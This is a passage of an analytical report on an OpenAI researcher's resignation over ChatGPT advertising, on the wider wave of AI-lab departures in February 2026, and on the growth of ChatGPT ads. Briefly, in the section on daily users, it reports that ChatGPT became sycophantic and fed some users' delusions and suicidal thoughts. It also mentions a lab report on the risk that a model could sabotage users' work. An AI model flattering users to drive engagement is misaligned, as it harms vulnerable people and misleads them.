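She did not explain how that pressure would grow. OpenAI hoped to earn little more than a dollar per free user in 2026. To earn much more from them, it would have to show more ads, charge advertisers more for each one or target the ads better, and looser rules could help with all three. Loosening a rule raises sales by the next quarter, while any loss of trust comes slowly and is hard to trace to a single change. Advertisers and sales staff will also ask for looser rules, and no one inside the company has a job that depends on keeping them tight.

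A company that depends on trust also has an incentive to keep its promises, which Hitzig gave little attention. People who suspect that ChatGPT is working for advertisers may stop confiding in it, which would make the archive less valuable, and they can try Claude or Gemini instead. Her argument holds only if the revenue from bending a rule exceeds that loss. This is plausible for small changes that few users notice but much less so for a flagrant breach such as selling conversations, so her argument gives more reason to expect gradual erosion of the rules than a scandal.

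Her forecast is also hard to check. She gave no date and did not say how large a change would confirm it. She counted the position of the ads among OpenAI's promises, though it was a feature of the ad test and not one of the five published principles. If OpenAI moved ads into the middle of an answer but kept them labelled and separate, she could say it had broken a promise, and the company could say it had kept all five principles.

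"I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical," Hitzig wrote, adding that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be a critical source of revenue. She noted that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month, more than ten times the price of a standard Netflix plan. She did not hold up Anthropic's ad-free pledge as a model, since Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and made its money differently. She called the choice between AI for the wealthy and AI that exploits everyone else a false one.

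### The Facebook precedent

Hitzig's main evidence was Facebook's history. The company promised in its early years that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, and she wrote that these commitments eroded under an advertising model that rewarded engagement above all else.

The history of the votes supports her argument well. Under Facebook's system, a proposed change went to a vote if at least 7,000 people commented on it. In November 2012 the company proposed to abolish the system and to combine its data with that of Instagram, which it had just bought. Enough people commented to force one last vote in December. According to DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012), 589,141 people voted against the changes and 79,731 voted for them. But the result would bind Facebook only if 30% of its users, about 300 million people, took part. Turnout was just under 0.07%, and Facebook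 went ahead. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that the company wanted the Instagram data for advertising, so in this case the lost vote was directly connected to the ad business.

Critics had doubted for years that the votes meant much. An earlier vote had the same 30% threshold, then about 60 million people, and researchers called it "democracy theatre," according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. A commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Facebook had designed its June 2012 vote to fail, because it notified only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the December vote, but turnout was still tiny, so poor publicity cannot have been the whole problem. Facebook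 had set the threshold itself and could be fairly sure that no vote would ever reach it.

Hitzig's other example is slightly overstated. She wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had "found" that Facebook privacy changes marketed as giving users more control did the opposite. The FTC alleged this in an eight-count complaint, which Facebook agreed to settle in November 2011 without admitting the allegation. The FTC noted in its announcement that a complaint "is not a finding or ruling" that a company broke the law.

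The allegations were still serious. The FTC said that in December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users might have marked as private, such as their lists of friends, without warning them or asking for approval. Carroll writes in *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, a summary of the case, that Facebook had presented that year's changes as giving users more control. Facebook also let outside apps see far more than they needed. In its formal complaint, the FTC (2012) described how a birthday reminder app could read the birthdays of a user's friends, even if those friends had never authorised it. The agency also said Facebook shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

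This last charge is the closest to what Hitzig feared at OpenAI, and the only one of the seven examples in the FTC's announcement that mentions advertisers. The others concern apps, a certification scheme, deleted accounts and the transfer of data from Europe. Facebook may well have opened up its users' data to grow faster, and a larger audience helped it sell ads. Hitzig interprets the changes as a result of advertising, but the FTC did not make that charge.

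The binding settlement barred Facebook from deceiving users about privacy, required their consent before the company overrode their settings, and imposed outside audits every two years for two decades. Each violation could cost the company up to $16,000. The order did not hold Facebook to its promises for long, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A company may break even an enforceable rule if it expects to earn more by doing so than it will have to pay.

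OpenAI has some important things in common with Facebook. Both built a huge free service before they had a way to make most of its users pay, collected very personal information, and published promises that they could later rewrite. Facebook abolished user votes on policy changes seven months after its IPO, and OpenAI was preparing for its own IPO when Hitzig wrote.

OpenAI's ad business differs from Facebook's, though. Facebook places ads in a feed, so it earns more the longer people scroll. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's ads and had earlier helped build Facebook's, said that ChatGPT's would look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is looking for. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, reports that she also expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever," whereas Facebook has always earned most of its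 revenue from them. If she is right, OpenAI has less reason than Facebook had to keep people using its product for longer, and it has other income if it turns an advertiser down.

Google is not a very comforting model, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* notes that Google's search ads have become noticeably more intrusive over the years. Search advertisers also don't usually need to know about the searcher's marriage, while OpenAI's test drew on past chats as well as the current question.

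ChatGPT's users can leave more easily than Facebook's could. Someone who switches to a rival chatbot loses little more than some saved history, whereas quitting Facebook in 2012 meant losing touch with friends who stayed. OpenAI therefore risks more by annoying its users than Facebook did, at least as long as a good rival stays free of ads.

Hitzig could have pressed harder on the temptation to favor a brand in a chatbot's answers, which Facebook never faced because it could choose which of a friend's posts to display but did not write them. OpenAI's model writes the answer itself, and a slight preference for one brand would be very hard to detect from outside. Simo said that the model would have no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it, and would then judge the product neutrally, even if some brands hated that. This is a sensible safeguard, but OpenAI designed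 it and could remove it without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Was OpenAI already chasing daily users?

Hitzig suggested that the erosion might already have begun. OpenAI reportedly optimised for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, and she thought it probably did so by making the model more flattering. She connected this to emotional dependence on chatbots, cases of "chatbot psychosis" that psychiatrists had documented, and allegations that ChatGPT had reinforced some users' suicidal thoughts.

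A company could end up with a flattering model without anyone asking for one. If people come back more often after answers that praise them, and the company prefers the versions of the model that bring people back, each round of choices will favour a little more praise. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this habit of telling users what they want to hear.

The public evidence that this happened at OpenAI is suggestive but incomplete. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* says that in 2025 the model became overly flattering and at times fed delusional thinking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings, but names no source. Heath describes the "code red" of December 2025 as an effort to speed up ChatGPT's growth. These reports make it likely that OpenAI wanted more frequent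 users and that it shipped a sycophantic model. They do not establish that it accepted the flattery to get those users, and Hitzig herself called this only "likely."

Pursuing daily users would not clearly break the ads principles either. OpenAI had promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but someone who opens the app for one minute every morning adds to the count of daily users and very little to time spent. Hitzig described the principle as a ban on optimizing engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue." That ban would be even weaker, since a company can nearly always give another reason for wanting people to come back. OpenAI could follow its rule as written and still build the dependence she was worried about.

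Hitzig's evidence fits poorly with an argument about ads, because OpenAI had trouble with flattery in 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads. Competition with Google and the hope of more subscribers already gave the company a reason to draw people back every day. Ads strengthen that incentive, because every visit by a free user can now bring in money as well as cost it. But a remedy that deals only with advertising would not remove the incentive, even if it eliminated ads entirely.

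### Three remedies and who could adopt them

Hitzig offered three options that technology companies could pursue to keep AI widely available without leaving themselves free to exploit what users tell it. Most of her precedents, however, involve a legal duty, and a company that adopted one of these options on its own would have to compete with rivals that had not.

Hitzig proposed a surcharge on companies that use AI at scale for valuable work once done by employees. The money would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else. Her example was a property website that uses AI to write listings or valuation reports. She compared the idea to US telecom policy, under which the Federal Communications Commission makes carriers pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for low-income people. Many states also add a charge to electricity bills to help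 poorer households.

A small surcharge could replace the early ad revenue. Businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or at least $20 billion a year at that rate. An extra 5% on those sales would match the $1 billion that OpenAI hoped to earn from its free users in 2026, provided that no customers left. Some probably would, because Anthropic could attract them by not adding the charge. It has far fewer free users to support, and it told Ars Technica that more than 80% of its revenue comes from enterprises.

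The telecom fund avoids this problem because every carrier has to contribute. An AI surcharge would need a similar law to last. Lawmakers would have to decide which work counts as "high-value" and how to treat businesses that run freely downloadable models on their own machines, since they have no supplier to bill them. Hitzig did not address these questions or say how the proceeds would reach users. Unless the rules prevented it, a company with few free users would be paying for a competitor's free users.

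Hitzig's second remedy would allow ads but give a board of independent experts and user representatives binding power over the data behind them. She wanted this board, "not a blog post of principles", to decide which conversational data ads could draw on, what counted as a material change of policy and what the company had to tell users.

One of her two partial precedents was German co-determination law, which makes large companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards. The law shows that a state can require private companies to share formal power with people who are not shareholders. But the shareholders' side normally has the casting vote in a tie, and choosing representatives for hundreds of millions of users in many countries would be much harder than electing them in a factory.

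Her other example was the Oversight Board at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on content moderation, but these cover what people may post, not how Meta uses data to sell ads, its main source of revenue. Hitzig acknowledged that critics had questioned the board's effectiveness, and Gizmodo claims that Meta "routinely ignored and flouted it."

A single company could afford this remedy more easily than the surcharge. The board would cost little to run and might reassure users who were thinking of leaving. The main expense would be the revenue lost when the board rejected a profitable way of targeting ads that competitors were free to use. Hitzig's own account of incentives implies that a company that had set up the board voluntarily would then have a reason to weaken or abolish it, as Facebook did with its votes.

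Lawmakers could remove that option by requiring such boards at all large AI companies. A regulator could also make a board a condition of something a company needs, as Delaware's attorney general did with OpenAI's safety committee in 2025. A regulator could require a committee with power over advertising data in a similar way. Of the three proposals, this one looks the most achievable, because a company would give up some control rather than a large, certain amount of money.

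**A data trust or cooperative.** Hitzig's last proposal would transfer control of the data from the company to an independent body with a legal duty to act in users' interests. She pointed to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that stores its members' encrypted health records and lets each member choose which research projects may use them. Members set its policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

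MIDATA's members chose to put their records there, and a research project can wait for a decision. But a chatbot has to read a message to reply to it, and it picks an ad moments later, so a trust could not approve each use separately. It would have to set standing rules, such as allowing ChatGPT to use past conversations to remember a user's preferences but not to choose ads. It would also need a way to check that the company followed those rules, since the conversations would still pass through the company's computers.

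A company that did this alone would give up a great deal, because it would have to ask permission to use conversations to improve its products and target its ads, while its rivals would not. A small firm that sold itself on privacy might accept those terms, but OpenAI, which told investors to expect years of losses followed by very rapid growth, had little reason to. SiliconANGLE called the idea "perhaps wishful thinking," which seems fair without an industry-wide law.

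### After the essay

OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNN (2026) asked for comment on the day the essay appeared. Heath published his interview with Simo that same day. He had recorded it the previous Friday, before Hitzig left, so Simo was not replying to her, though parts of the interview can be read as an answer to the comparison with Facebook.

A month later, on March 11, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had hired Hitzig for its new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Anthropic named her among the institute's founding hires and said she would connect its economics research to the training and development of its models. She is also due to become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy.

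Hitzig's move to Anthropic gave OpenAI's defenders an easy retort, similar to one the company had used in 2025 against former employees who opposed its restructuring. No published evidence shows that she was already talking to Anthropic when she wrote the essay, and changing employers doesn't weaken her argument about incentives. The argument also applies to Anthropic, because its ad-free pledge is a policy it can change.

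## The argument in the press in February and March 2026

Hitzig's essay appeared the same week that several other people left AI companies, and within days journalists were writing about a wave of resignations. Some commentators thought insiders were confirming that AI companies put revenue ahead of safety. Others thought the press had lumped together a few unrelated career moves.

### The events of that week

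Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which studied ways to prevent misuse of its models. His last day was also Monday, February 9, and he posted his farewell letter on X before going in to work, as he explained in *Why I Left Anthropic*. In the letter, he thanked his colleagues and listed work he had done there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research into why chatbots flatter people. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." He also wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

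Sharma did not say what those pressures were or which decisions they had affected. In a footnote he said he had written more about them in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. He also seems not to have intended the letter as a protest. Later that week he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected invitations from news programmes. His letter therefore only loosely fits the definition of a public resignation.

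Some coverage made the letter sound more like an accusation. MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality* reported that Sharma had pointed to a gap between Anthropic's public stance on safety and its internal practices, though the letter never mentions that stance. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

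Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's co-founders, resigned within about a day of each other. Wu had led the company's work on reasoning, and Ba was a senior research leader. Neither criticised xAI. Wu wrote warmly about his colleagues and said that a small team armed with AI could "move mountains." Ba wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the gradients used to adjust AI models during training. Half of xAI's 12 founders had by then left. Musk said that he had reorganised the company to speed up its growth, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people."

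On the day Hitzig's essay appeared, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team, which it created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist." Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that Achiam told Platformer the team's research was "wrapping up." OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, but Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* noted that the company did not say where.

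As far as the reports show, nobody resigned over the closure. Management made the decision, so it is evidence of OpenAI's direction rather than of pressure from staff. It is only modest evidence, because a company can close a team and continue its work. But OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, and outsiders could not check whether the work had continued this time.

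Many articles also mentioned the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported on February 10 that the company had fired her in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and that the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false."

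### Did the departures have anything in common?

Rowland Manthorpe, the technology correspondent of Sky News, thought the resignations had very little in common. In *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* (2026), he pointed out that Sharma had left for vague reasons to do with values, that Hitzig had specific concerns about ads and user data, and that the people leaving xAI had hardly explained themselves. Whizy Kim of Tech Brew had written the day before that the reasons varied but had a "throughline": people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns.

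Manthorpe's description fits the record better than Kim's. Wu and Ba built models, and neither mentioned ethics. Hitzig and Sharma, who worked at different companies, both described pressure to set principles aside, which gives Kim's reading some support. But only Hitzig named the source of the pressure and explained how it would work.

The people who left in February had no common motive, so their number adds very little to what each of them said. By contrast, if a dozen engineers left a factory in one week and all mentioned the same boiler, even someone who knew nothing about boilers would have good reason to worry about it. Hitzig's own case rests on the effects of selling ads, so it would be just as strong or weak if nobody else had left that week.

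The lack of a shared demand probably made the departures easier for the companies to ignore. Earlier protests had worked best when a large group made one specific demand. If OpenAI had given up ads, that would not have satisfied Sharma, who worked at another company. No concession could have satisfied Wu or Ba, because they had made no demands.

### Was there a wave?

Manthorpe also interviewed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who thought the wave was partly an illusion. He thought AI had become a bigger subject, so journalists reported more of the departures and the public noticed more clusters. But he also said that more powerful and widely used systems were causing heated debates inside the companies, and that those debates might be pushing more worried employees to leave.

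The evidence on coverage is thin. Fortune (2026) later reported that Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and that Sharma's drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. These figures don't clearly show that safety researchers' farewells had begun to attract more attention on X, although 48 hours is a short period to count. Interest in AI as a whole was very high that week. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, had not resigned, but his essay comparing the moment to the eve of the pandemic drew 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Shevlin may well be right that journalists had become more willing to report departures, but testing this would require counting the departures they ignored.

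Some figures exist for how fast people leave AI companies. The venture-capital firm SignalFire measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British data company, compared hires with departures in research and advanced engineering. Nolan (2026) published Zeki's results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* in August, too late for the February commentators to use.

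| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

If people leave at a steady pace, OpenAI's 67% retention rate means that about 18% leave each year, and Anthropic's 80% means about 11%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed more than 11,000 people in early 2026, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. At those rates, roughly 20 to 40 of them would leave in an ordinary week. The articles about a wave named Hitzig, Sharma, Wu and Ba, and CNN counted at least five more departures at xAI. Nine departures are well within normal turnover. Others surely left that week without posting about it, but the reported departures alone do not show that more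 people than usual were leaving.

The losses among xAI's founders look less dramatic by the same arithmetic. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 12 would lose about five people in a little under three years, and xAI had lost six. That is still a bad sign for the company, because founders usually own large stakes and have more reason to stay than ordinary staff. CNN was right that so many departures from xAI in so few days stood out, but they came during a merger and a reorganisation, which often cause people to leave.

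Zeki's ratios are of limited use here because they depend on hiring as well as departures. A company that hires 570 people and loses 100 scores 5.7. If it stopped hiring the next year and lost another 100, it would score zero, even though its staff were leaving no faster. The ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic are also for 2025, before the exits in question.

Neither company recorded why people left. Many were simply changing employers. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but others may have wanted better pay or shares in a faster-growing company. The imbalance was a problem for OpenAI whatever the reasons, and it existed before ChatGPT had ads.

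The claim about a wave was mainly about safety staff, and the figures for them are weaker. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its safety staff, but this was one person's count at one company, 18 months before Hitzig resigned. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how many safety staff there were. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat gives her total as about 373 people at the four companies, or 3.4% of their staff. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three.

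Mentat criticises the estimate for leaving "safety" undefined, and a broader or narrower definition could change it a great deal. If the estimate is right, ordinary turnover would remove 40 to 70 safety staff a year from the four companies, or about one a week. In the week of February 9, the press identified one safety departure, Sharma's, or two if Hitzig's work on early safety policies counts. It would take many more weeks of data to tell whether two departures in a week meant that the rate had risen.

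Olson's estimate also suggests why individual exits could still matter. A company with 200 safety researchers can lose one and carry on, but at xAI one resignation could remove a third or half of the safety team.

### Were the people leaving referees?

A couple of weeks after Hitzig resigned, the London business newspaper City AM published *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* The article argued that the costs of training and running models put companies under growing pressure to turn experiments into "money-making machines", so the people hired to think about long-term risks found themselves in organisations "running at breakneck speed". It presented Hitzig's job as one created to ask difficult questions.

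City AM described the working conditions plausibly, but "referees" is the wrong word. A referee works for neither team and can stop the game. Hitzig and Sharma were employees, and neither was reported to have the power to hold back a product. Beiermeister was more senior, but she was not independent either. OpenAI, whose plans she opposed, could dismiss her and did, whether or not for the reason it gave.

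A club doctor would be a better comparison. The doctor can say a player should not play, and the manager can ignore the advice, but the club is still worse off when a good doctor leaves. Sharma had built defences against bioterrorism and helped put them into use, and Anthropic would need someone else to do that kind of work. How much the departure hurt Anthropic depends on how quickly it found a replacement, which no commentator reported.

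The distinction affects the remedy. Persuading referees to stay would make sense if they were leaving, but if the companies never had any, keeping Hitzig and Sharma in their jobs would not have supplied them. The closest thing OpenAI had to a referee was the safety committee of its nonprofit's board, and none of the people who left in February sat on it.

Casey Newton had noticed an earlier version of the problem in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he wrote that Meta, Google and Twitter had each hired idealistic people to build safeguards into their products, and noted that the letter's signers offered few details. Sharma's footnote suggests that confidentiality still limited what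 departing employees could prove in 2026.

### If companies only want profit

"Digital Disconnect," a column by the Indian news site ABP Live that Doonited News republished, took the most pessimistic view. The columnist granted that dissent from within "carries symbolic weight" because it showed that people inside the companies were arguing about the ethics of AI as a practical matter. But the columnist thought "any internal rebellion" would solve little until companies stopped being greedy, and did not expect them ever to stop.

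The conclusion does not follow. A company that cares only about profit, and always will, will still abandon a product if fines, lost customers or a shortage of engineers cost it more than the product earns. It will respond to those costs more readily than a company with other motives, because it has no other reason to keep doing something unprofitable. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and it did not have to become less interested in money to do so.

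The columnist came close to this point elsewhere, noting that OpenAI's promises about ads were voluntary and blaming the "Wild, Wild West" state of AI on a lack of strict policies. If that is the problem, staff who give lawmakers evidence could help fix it. The columnist is really making the narrower claim that resignations cannot work by shaming a company, which the earlier record mostly supports.

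In February 2026, though, neither costs nor law seemed likely to influence the companies soon. Dimitri Zabelin, a senior AI analyst at the private investment data company PitchBook, told Hannah Pedone of MarketWatch that investors were not worried enough about safety to change where they put their money. He said this could change if regulation reduced returns or if so many technical staff left that the models got worse. Low (2026) reproduced Pedone's article in *More Senior AI Firm Staff Are Resigning, Issuing Warnings About Risks*.

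Regulation looked remote. Axios reported on February 12 that the business and technology worlds were obsessed with the warnings but that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress." It added that most people at the AI companies remained confident they could manage the technology without great harm. A lawmaker who wanted testimony against the industry could have found it that week, but plenty of insiders could also have testified in the industry's defense.

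The journalist Sree Sreenivasan was impatient with the people who resigned. In *Is it Already too Late for the AI Whistleblowers?*, on sreenet, he argued that a whistleblower goes to Congress and testifies that a company is misleading people or covering up harm, and that Sharma's letter fell far short of that, with Hitzig's essay only a little closer. He thought it understandable if readers gave little weight to "mid-level resignations and lightweight whistleblowing".

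Sreenivasan was right that neither of them disclosed any wrongdoing. But Hitzig made an argument about the future, which readers can assess from public facts whatever her rank. He also called her proposal a "blue ribbon commission" and a non-starter with the Trump administration. Such commissions normally give advice, whereas Hitzig wanted a board with binding power. His judgement about the administration applies to a law requiring such boards, but not to a board a company set up voluntarily.

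On February 10, the day after Sharma left, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the work of people using it. The company judged the risk "very low but not negligible." Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched an earlier model, Opus 4.5, so it would have published this one anyway. Readers still saw it as a quick response to the resignation. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) describes how people combined Sharma's letter and the report into a single story about a company under pressure to prove it was serious.

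South First still thought the letter had some effect. When someone responsible for safeguards leaves with a letter about values, people read the company's next safety documents with the letter in mind. This could eventually hurt Anthropic, which sells itself partly on trust. No customer or regulator had yet cited the letter as a reason for acting differently.

### The coming share offerings

CNN connected the departures to money more directly, noting that they came as OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward IPOs, which could speed up the companies' growth but would also bring "intense scrutiny." It also described a conflict between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue.

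An approaching IPO may have contributed to Hitzig's exit, because a company that wants to sell shares has to show how it will earn money from its users, and ads are one way to do that. There is less evidence for this explanation in the other cases. Sharma mentioned pressures but not revenue, and Wu and Ba left a company that was reorganising after a merger. Share offerings also give employees a reason to stay. Staff at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic stock before an IPO was drawing people to those companies. Someone who leaves early may give up a large sum, so resigning is a better sign of conviction than a social media post, though people usually keep the shares they have already earned.

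The scrutiny that CNN mentioned could have given resignations more influence. Musk reportedly planned to sell shares in the combined SpaceX and xAI as early as June, and Fortune (2026) warned that the founders' departures could complicate the sale and "spook potential investors," especially if more people left. According to eMarketer's *xAI brain drain escalates pressure in the AI arms race*, investors and business customers treat the loss of founders as a sign of uncertain management, and temporary leaders can delay decisions about releases and safety limits. Musk answered that there had been "very few regretted departures" and that xAI was moving faster than its rivals.

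These were predictions about people who had not protested. Investors had reason to worry about losing Wu and Ba, whatever the two men's motives for leaving, because they knew how to build models. By Zabelin's test, departures like theirs were the most likely to cost a company money. Hitzig and Sharma had published criticisms, but no one suggested that ChatGPT or Claude would get worse without them, so by the same test their resignations threatened almost no direct loss.

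Investors did not desert Anthropic. Sreenivasan noted that it raised $30 billion that same week, at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors must have agreed to most of the terms before Sharma posted his letter, so the deal is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a more damaging letter. It does show that a warning from the leader of a safety research team was not enough to make them pull out at the last minute.

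### The case for ads

OpenAI had defenders too, although they mostly argued for advertising in general and did not answer Hitzig by name. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, responded to calls for limits on ads in AI products with *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*. It made much the same point about access as OpenAI, that ads move the cost from users to businesses that want to reach them. a16z, a venture-capital firm with a financial interest in the industry's growth, likewise called ads the best way to bring an online service to as many people as possible.

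This is a good argument against a ban, but Hitzig had objected only to leaving OpenAI free to rewrite its rules. R Street wants companies to compete with different business models and let people choose, so it could reply that customers will enforce the rules. An ad-free rival does put some pressure on OpenAI, but only against changes that customers notice.

In *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, arranges possible ad formats from "obvious," such as banner ads, to "hidden," such as commercial content mixed into the answer. OpenAI's proposal was clearly at the obvious end. R Street's confidence in customers is reasonable there, because anyone can see a labelled box and decide to use Claude instead. It is much less reasonable toward the hidden end. Even when an ad is obvious, users cannot easily see which of their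 past chats OpenAI used to choose it. Hitzig mostly feared less visible changes like these.

The evidence on users gave OpenAI little reason to retreat from its plans for ads. Forrester surveyed a panel of consumers and concluded that most would put up with ads in return for free access to chatbots. They disliked ads that were hard to tell apart from information and did not want companies to use their personal data without permission. Forrester also cited Meltwater, which tracks social media and found that people discussing OpenAI's Super Bowl commercial were critical of its plans for ads. But complaining online takes little effort, and what panel members say they will tolerate is an imperfect guide to what they will do. OpenAI's managers could reasonably have expected complaints but few cancellations.

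### What the commentators left unmeasured

Most of the argument that February was about what the departures meant, with very little data on their effects. The articles reported views, valuations and the number of founders still at xAI. None compared the number of safety staff who left in the first quarter of 2026 with the number in earlier quarters, or separated people who objected to a decision from people who had found a better job. Olson estimated the size of the safety workforce but not how quickly it was losing people.

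The effect on recruitment could have been more important than the departures, and it received even less attention. If Hitzig's essay led ten strong candidates to refuse offers from OpenAI, it hurt the company more than her own exit did. Outsiders would not see this, because people who turn down a job rarely announce it. OpenAI could have compared how many candidates accepted its offers before and after February 11, and asked those who refused whether ads had influenced them.

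No commentator had figures for users or advertisers either. Someone who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription that week might have read Hitzig's essay, seen Anthropic's commercials or preferred a new model, and a count of cancellations could not show which. A survey could have asked people who left whether they had heard of Hitzig. Advertisers would have been easier to study, since a reporter could have called the brands in the test and asked whether the essay had made them hesitate.

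## What happened to ChatGPT advertising after Hitzig left

Advertisers showed little sign of hesitating. Target, Ford and Adobe were among the first brands in the test, and three large ad-buying groups, WPP Media, Omnicom and Dentsu, joined at the launch. More than 600 advertisers had signed up by March 26, about six weeks after Hitzig's essay, according to PPC Land (2026). She had predicted that OpenAI would probably follow its own rules at first and loosen them as the ad business grew.

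### From a test to a business

By March 26 the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, and OpenAI said it would soon start pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In April it cut the minimum an advertiser had to spend from $200,000 to $50,000. Late that month it began showing ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The February test had covered only logged-in adults. The CPM, the price of a thousand showings, fell from $60 at the start to as low as $25 nine weeks later.

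The number of advertisers was rising, and PPC Land connects the lower prices to OpenAI's efforts to bring in more buyers, so it is unlikely that prices fell because brands were avoiding ChatGPT over its reputation. Ads for logged-out users also gave OpenAI more space to sell. But the lower prices did change the company's incentives. At $25, it has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn what it earned at $60, unless better targeting makes each ad more valuable.

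On May 5, OpenAI opened a test version of its Ads Manager, which lets businesses create their own ads, and began letting them pay per click rather than each time an ad was shown (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Small and medium-sized businesses soon accounted for what OpenAI called a "material share" of its ad business. By August 11, OpenAI had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

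OpenAI announced on August 31 that ChatGPT ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By then it had tens of thousands of advertisers and sold ads in more than 40 countries. Rijo reported that 63 countries were open to advertisers by September 24 (*OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026). Another count for August is 89 countries, perhaps because it includes places where users saw ads but local businesses could not yet buy them.

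OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the newest figures at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. Retailers spend unusually heavily on ads around that day, and a run rate assumes that spending will continue all year, so the $2 billion figure is a safer guide to the size of the business.

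OpenAI's ad revenue for the whole of 2026 will be much lower than its run rate. If the run rate rose fairly smoothly between the published figures, the total would be roughly $700 million to $900 million. That is near the $1 billion that OpenAI had once hoped to earn from free users in 2026, but it later set higher targets. PPC Land gives its internal target for ads as $2.4 billion for the year and $11 billion in later years, while The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* reports that in April it expected $2.5 billion. On this estimate, OpenAI will earn only about a third of what it had planned for 2026, even though its ad business grew thirtyfold in eight months.

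The rest of OpenAI was also behind plan. Its total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Ads made up 4% of total revenue if their run rate was $2 billion, or 6% if it was $3 billion, so Fidji Simo's forecast that they would remain a minority of revenue has held easily. But ads were growing while total revenue was flat, which gives managers who have missed their targets good reason to favour ads.

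### Purchases, measurement and cookies

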